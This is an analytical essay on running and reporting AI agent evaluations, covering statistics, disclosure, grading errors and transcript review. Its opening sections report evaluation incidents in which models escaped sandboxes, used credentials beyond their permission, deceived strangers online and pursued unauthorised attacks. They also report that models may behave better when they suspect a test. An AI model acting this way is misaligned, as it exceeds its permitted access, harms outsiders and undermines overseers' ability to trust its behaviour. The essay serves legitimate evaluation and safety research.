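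Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. The two rates measure different things, because AISI also counted failed attempts and many of Anthropic's runs may never have gone online. AISI's task was also hard and sometimes misdescribed, which probably raised its rate.

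Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts with edited evidence. Mythos 5 acted much the same when given clearer signs that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clear rules about permitted targets would probably help with some models, but they can't replace limits on network access.

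### How these conditions affect the measurement

An agent's score on an impossible task doesn't measure the skill the evaluator meant to test. If a quarter of runs are impossible and the agent solves 80% of the rest, it will score 60% (0.75 × 80%). An evaluator who doesn't know about the impossible runs will think the agent is weaker than it is.

When a prompt describes a solvable task as impossible, the result depends partly on whether the agent doubts its instructions and on what it is willing to do when it believes it has no permitted option. AISI learned something important about what the agent is willing to do, but that doesn't measure hacking skill. An agent that spends hours trying to persuade a maintainer also isn't spending those hours on the simulated network.

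With the filters switched off, the tested system differs from the one most customers use. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Fable's score on hacking tasks may therefore include answers from both models.

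Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, an earlier version, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The unfiltered runs therefore show how the model can behave, but they would poorly predict what happens when a customer gives the public product the same task.

Open internet access can also make runs depend on one another. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files, with instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. The first agent did not have this help, so the later agents' results depended partly on the order of the runs. Another model tested afterwards may also benefit from the first model's work.

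The usual formulas for sampling error assume independent runs. If every pair of *n* runs has the same correlation *ρ* between outcomes, the runs give only as much information about the average as this number of independent runs:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 43 runs are equivalent to 43 / 5.2, or about 8, independent runs. AISI's actual correlation is unknown and would vary between pairs of runs, but the formula shows why even a little sharing matters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent and the models equally likely to act this way, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs only about 2% of the time. Because the runs shared accounts and files, the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than the 2% figure implies.

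### Anthropic's test with weakened sandboxes

Newer models may be less likely to use access they weren't meant to have. Pogorelec reports that in a test with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The test is probably Siren, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes on Anthropic's safeguards blog. Siren gives a model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. If the 3.1% comes from this test, it must exclude many cases in which the model left the sandbox and did nothing worse. An evaluator concerned mainly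 with containment would need to know how often the model left the sandbox at all.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in situations like these. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary work, where sandboxes are usually stronger and temptations rarer. The test also doesn't measure whether a model could break out of a well-built sandbox, because Anthropic supplied the weakness.

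It also doesn't show how Mythos 5.2 would behave in a test like AISI's, where the task was to attack a network. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task with no solution inside the permitted scope and reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. A model that rarely misuses outside access during routine work may do so much more often when its task is to attack a network.

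The model may also be behaving well because it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate Anthropic audit that examined models' internal activity. The auditors judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Some of the improvement in the sandbox test could therefore disappear outside tests, but the audit can't show how much.

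Siren also offers some evidence about AISI's missing instructions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, and giving the model a tool to report weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of 25% to 1%. However, an evaluator who adds such instructions is no longer measuring what the model does without them.

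### Responsibility for harm to outsiders

When an outside evaluator runs a vendor's model, the evaluator and the vendor both have some control over what it does. In the AISI incident, AISI chose the task, the prompt, the network access and the monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models and let AISI switch off the filters, and the people the agents contacted had no say in these decisions.

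The evaluator should be mainly responsible for containing a run, because only the evaluator can watch it and stop it in time. AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled what happened. But the vendor knows more about how it trained the model and has tested it for longer. An evaluator may reasonably rely on the vendor's warnings, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in its own four incidents. Anthropic also says Claude should behave appropriately even when other protections fail. A containment error by the evaluator therefore doesn't excuse the vendor for a model that deceives strangers.

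A vendor may also run tests built by an outside partner, as Anthropic did in its four incidents. The partner could have prevented the harm by isolating the environment properly, and Anthropic could have checked the connection before running its models without their filters.

Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber filters. This is reasonable, since these models can do serious damage. However, it also gives the vendor more power over the organisations that test its products. Requirements about isolation and monitoring protect outsiders, but a vendor could also use requirements to keep out a critical evaluator. Publishing the requirements and applying them equally would reduce this risk.

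Evaluations with open internet access can reveal dangers before a model reaches the public, which is a good reason to run them but doesn't justify relying on strangers to contain them. AISI's incident revealed deceptive behaviour that it had not expected. But the maintainer who refused the malicious code was doing a safety check that AISI had not arranged, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success. This applies to companies too, since CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a private security tester whose models also exploited parts of the open internet.

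After an incident, outsiders depend on the evaluator or vendor to tell them what happened, because they can't tell from a fake account who is running it. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub about the incident and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

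AISI and Anthropic both have an interest in how the public judges their part in these events. AISI plans an independent review by METR. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside a separate report from AISI, so outsiders can at least compare the vendor's account of that incident with the evaluator's.

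## How to run and report a tool-based evaluation

Before choosing tools, an evaluator should write down the claim that the score has to support, because the claim determines which tools the agents should have.

In January 2026, NIST announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers language models and agents, and its voluntary practices fall into three groups: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this draft with more specific advice for outside evaluators. The network includes government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

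The International Network asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure and to state what the definition leaves out. It then takes three design principles from NIST's draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. Comparability always requires the same grading for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model can do. The same reasoning applies to tools:

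| Claim | Condition to run | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer from what it already knows | No tools | How well it uses tools |
| Model A does this work better than model B with the same equipment | Shared tools in one harness | Whether the order holds in another harness |
| Model A gains more from its vendor's web tools than model B does from its own | Shared tools, then built-in tools | Whether the gain comes from the search product or from the model's practice with it |
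| Product A does this work better than product B | Each vendor's full agent | Which part of the product is better |

The International Network formally leaves agent evaluations out of its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For harness and sandbox design, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other sources. NIST has since turned to uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves what people can do. It opened a draft on them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24.

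### An example protocol

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A or model B is better at questions that require a spreadsheet and a web page, like the one about bus fares. The main claim compares the two models when they use the same tools, and the other conditions help to explain the result.

1. Before the first run, write down the main claim, the analysis and a rule for each kind of failure.
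2. Write private questions and have two people solve each one separately. Keep 450 on which they agree: 50 for adjusting prompts and settings, and 400 for the final test.
3. Give both models the same number of rounds of adjustment on the 50 questions.
4. Run both models in four conditions. Without tools, the spreadsheet goes into the prompt as text. With shared tools, both models get the same search service, page fetcher and local shell. With built-in tools, the harness and shell stay the same and each model gets its vendor's own search and page fetching. In the last condition, each model runs in its vendor's full agent.
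5. Make three attempts at every question in every condition, in random order and within one week. Start each attempt in a fresh sandbox with the same file permissions and network limits, and block the same sites in every web tool.
6. Stop each attempt after 2 million tokens or 60 minutes. If more than a few attempts on the 50 practice questions hit a limit, raise it for both models.
7. Rerun attempts that the evaluator's own software broke. Count a failure of a vendor's tool against the system that includes it, and also report the score without those attempts.
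8. Check the reference answers again on the last day, in case a web page has changed.

This makes 9,600 attempts, 7,200 of them with tools.

The check in step 2 matters because faulty questions can hide real differences between agents. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If 30% of a test's questions were impossible to pass, a 10-point lead on the rest would shrink to 7 points overall.

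The split in step 2 differs from the International Network's starting point of 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 450 questions, that would leave only 90 to 135 for the comparison. The network also says that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more than the percentage, so 50 may be enough. Whatever the split, nobody should look at the final questions while adjusting the prompts.

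### How many questions and attempts

The evaluator can estimate the standard error of the gap between two models before running the test:

standard error ≈ √((*m* − *f* + *f*/*k*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of attempts at each. The share of outcomes that change when the evaluator switches models is *m*, and the share that change when the evaluator simply repeats a run is *f*. The formula assumes that the models are close in overall score and that their results vary about equally between runs. Liu and Han's hard coding tasks gave 26% for *m* and 13% for *f*, which leads to these estimates:

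| Questions | Attempts at each | Attempts per model | Standard error | Gap the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 2.1 points | 6 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1.5 points | 4 points |

Adding questions helps more than repeating runs, but the evaluator has to write and check the new questions. Without repeats, the evaluator also can't tell how much results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

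Repeated runs also measure reliability, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises as relevant to NIST's guidance. An agent that always passes the same 60% of questions gets the same average score as one that has a 60% chance on every question. But if each question is attempted three times, the first agent passes 60% of the questions on all three attempts, and the second passes about 22% (0.6³). A customer who can't check each answer would much prefer the first agent.

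### What each result would justify

For each question, the evaluator subtracts model B's share of successful attempts from model A's. If A succeeds in all three attempts and B in one of three, the difference is 0.67. The gap between the models is the average of the 400 differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √400. With the planned standard error of 2.1 points, a 95% interval extends about 4 points in each direction.

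| Possible result | Sentence it would justify |
|---|---|
| With shared tools, A leads by 7 points (3 to 11) | "With these tools and this harness, model A answers more questions of this kind than model B." |
| With shared tools, A leads by 2 points (−2 to 6) | "The test did not establish which model is better with these tools." |
| With shared tools, A leads by 0.5 points (−3.6 to 4.6) | "With these tools, any difference between the models is probably smaller than 5 points." |
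| A's lead is 8 points larger with built-in tools than with shared ones (2 to 14) | "Changing to the vendors' web tools helped model A more than model B. The test does not show why." |
| A leads in the full agents but not with shared tools | "Product A did better than product B in the week of the test." |
| A leads without tools, but the models are within 5 points of each other with shared tools | "Model A knew more of the answers, but the shared tools removed most or all of its advantage." |

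The interval in the fourth row is wider because it compares two gaps. The fifth row doesn't justify saying that product A's harness is better unless the interval for the change between conditions also excludes zero. The last row needs a similar check on how much the gap shrank.

The evaluator named one main comparison in advance because testing four conditions creates more chances for a false positive. If the models were equally good in every condition and the four tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one of the four 95% intervals would exclude zero.

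NIST also describes a more elaborate method, a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's accuracy. In data from 22 models on three benchmarks, it often measured uncertainty more precisely. When comparing two models on the same questions, the average difference is easier for outsiders to check.

### What a report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to work out which system the evaluator tested and to notice when two reports describe different tests.

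| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning settings, and whether the vendor's safety filters were on |
| Harness and tools | Version of each, which tools were on, who executed the calls, and any settings that change the results |
| Dates | First and last day of testing in each condition |
| Prompts | Full text, including tool descriptions, and which parts the vendor hides |
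| Questions | Benchmark version, number planned and number run |
| Permissions | User rights, readable and writable folders, network access, and how the agent got approval for actions |
| Blocked sites | Every address pattern, and which tools the block covers |
| Limits | Tokens, time, steps and computing resources, with the number of attempts that hit each limit |
| Failed calls | Number by tool and cause, and how the evaluator scored the affected attempts |
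| Grading | Grader version, and the share of attempts it graded |
| Cost | Tokens and dollars per attempt, with the prices used |
| Transcripts | Where to get them, what they omit, and how the evaluator reviewed them |

Even the number of tasks run can matter. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. An agent that passed 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

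CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setting was preferred. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in cybersecurity tests it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two SWE-bench Verified scores for what seemed to be the same model. The scores were about 10 points apart, and an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository didn't settle which one to cite. They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving each field 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 1 for full disclosure:

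| | Eight agent benchmarks | Four benchmarks without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software image in which the agents worked. Several gave only a label that the maintainers could later attach to different software.

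One auditor assigned these scores after reading each paper once, but had only the abstract and code repository for two of them. Some decisions look inconsistent. SWE-bench got 0.5 for its settings and AgentBench got 1, although both papers state how they sampled answers and how many attempts they made, and both omit the software that ran the open models. Giving SWE-bench full marks would raise the agent average only from 0.38 to 0.39, so the overall result doesn't depend on that decision. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that the harness field pulls the agent average down, but removing that field would lower the average to 0.36.

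The audit is better evidence about these twelve papers than about current practice, because it covers papers that introduced benchmarks, and vendors and evaluators publish most new scores elsewhere. A high disclosure score also doesn't mean the evaluation was sound.

### Errors in grading and logging

An evaluator can follow a good protocol and still publish a wrong score if the software that grades and logs the attempts is faulty. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated results from two public leaderboards without running any agents.

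The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on TAU-bench's airline tasks, both in a harness written for that benchmark and in a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks whose solution uses the booking database, scores were 13 points lower with the general-purpose harness.

TAU-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer gives a stop signal. The general harness often sent a closing message and quit before that point, so the software recorded the attempt as a failure without grading it. The grader ran on 98% of attempts in the specialised harness but only 51% in the general one. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own rule, the general harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap between the two harnesses closed.

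Leaving out the ungraded attempts would also have been wrong. The general harness would have scored roughly 59% (30/51), because the attempts that reached the grader were more successful than the others.

Part of the correction depends on a lenient scoring rule. TAU-bench passes any attempt at a read-only task that leaves the database unchanged, and most of the gain came from these tasks. On tasks that require changing the database, accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%. The same rule applies to both harnesses, so the tie is fair on this benchmark, but it is weak evidence that they would serve real customers equally well.

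The leaderboard also overstated some costs because its logs recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer request and once for the call inside it, and the total included both. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct count. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99.

Because the fault doubles the listed cost of only some runs, it can change which harness looks cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5's listed cost on CORE-Bench was almost twice as high with CORE-Agent as with Claude Code. If the CORE-Agent figure was doubled, the two runs cost about the same. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis adjusts for the leaderboard's costs, so it may contain the same error.

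Liu also examined τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and found that regrading old transcripts with new software can change the results. A correct, announced fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the software misidentified the type of four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated user's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed a result.

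Liu proposes these checks:

- Report the share of attempts that reached the grader, and count the rest separately.
- Count each model call once, and publish the ratio between the raw total and the corrected one. A ratio of exactly 2 would reveal the double counting.
- Label every recorded action with who produced it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- State the grader's version with every score. After regrading, publish the scores before and after, and stop the process if too many replayed tool calls fail.
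- Put a list of known errors inside the data archive, because people who have already downloaded the data may never see a notice on the website.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers confirmed its faults within five weeks and added warnings, but as of November 3 they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archives. Liu's first method also missed 73 attempts that the software had graded, and Liu published a correction. The study covers only two leaderboards, so it doesn't show how common these errors are, but the checks take little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway.

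### Computing resources

The computer an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. The strictest gave each task exactly the memory and processing power the benchmark recommends and stopped the task's environment as soon as it used more. The most generous had no limit.

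| | Attempts that failed because of infrastructure | Change in score from the strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended resources as a strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Limit at three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Slightly below 2 points, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Raising them further let the agent solve more tasks. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any code. A model that writes the calculation itself can still succeed under that limit. The limit therefore affects which approaches score well on the benchmark.

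The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times. If 13% of outcomes change when an evaluator repeats a run, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so chance could nearly explain it.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises treating leads under 3 points sceptically unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the rigorous tests covered only Claude models. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured the effect. The random order in the example protocol would spread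 such effects over both models.

### Reviewing transcripts

Transcripts can reveal shortcuts, leaked answers and broken tools that don't show up in a score. The tool conditions would produce 7,200 transcripts, so the evaluator would need to use language models, as CAISI did, to select the ones people should check.

CAISI recommends starting with reviewer models that flag too much, such as every internet search, and refining their instructions after people have checked the flags. Cases where the reviewer models disagree help to find unclear rules. The reviewers' input must also include whether the attempt passed, because they often couldn't determine this from the transcript alone. Stating the rules more clearly in the tested model's own prompt also reduced false alarms.

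CAISI doesn't publish error rates for its reviewers, but the automated checks that Wang et al. and El Lahib et al. used to find leaks made substantial errors. The International Network asks evaluators to compare automated reviews with human labels on a representative sample.

Suppose 2% of the 7,200 transcripts contain a shortcut, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the clean ones:

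| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 130 | 14 |
| No shortcut | 353 | 6,703 |

Only 27% of the flags are correct, so reporting the number of flags would greatly exaggerate the problem. People also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the reviewer missed. If the reviewer missed 14 cases, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. Finding none in 300 only establishes, with 95% confidence, that missed cases make up less than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, which could still mean up to 67 missed cases.

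The records can also mislead reviewers. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 archived airline records listed the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

Once people have confirmed a shortcut, the evaluator can close it and rerun the attempt. CAISI suggests discarding affected attempts if violations are rare, and adding a judge to the grading to automatically fail attempts that break the rules if violations are common.

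### Secrecy, cost and changing tools

Vendors may object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, such as hidden instructions or how their search ranks pages. Most of the disclosure list isn't affected, because it consists of the evaluator's own choices and counts from the evaluator's logs. For a secret prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash, a short code computed from the text. Readers can compare hashes to check whether two tests used the same prompt without seeing it. But only the vendor can compute the hash of instructions it adds on its own servers, and a hash doesn't reveal whether the prompt gave the model an advantage.

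Some vendors already disclose more. NVIDIA has published its prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules with each release since Nemotron 3 Nano. It also gives away the Nemotron models, so it has less to protect than a company that sells access to a closed model.

Publishing transcripts can leak an evaluator's private questions. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative part of the test. If that is impossible, the evaluator can still publish the configuration and explain how the review worked.

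Expense is a weak objection to disclosure but a stronger one to the testing itself. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added automatic record-keeping to two open harnesses with about 30 lines of code each. Attempts in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost an average of about $1.84, and at that rate the example protocol's 7,200 attempts with tools would cost about $13,000. The total may be lower if that average includes calls counted twice. Checking 483 flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would also take about 80 hours.

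An evaluator who can't afford all four conditions should run only the one that matches the main claim. Running only the shared-tools condition would take 2,400 attempts and cost about $4,400. A single condition supports a narrower conclusion, but it's better than spreading the same money over four conditions with too few questions in each. The International Network says that what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise remains an open question.

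Reports on vendor tools go out of date, sometimes within weeks. An old report still helps readers interpret the old score, and its exact dates let them check whether the vendor has announced changes since, though not whether it has made unannounced ones.

To check for unannounced changes, the evaluator can rerun the same 100 questions from the evaluation every few months with the same model and settings, which costs about $550 per system at three attempts per question. If 13% of outcomes differ between identical runs, the standard error of the difference between two runs' scores is about 2 points. This check would reliably detect a shift of 6 points or more in the score on those questions but often miss a smaller one.
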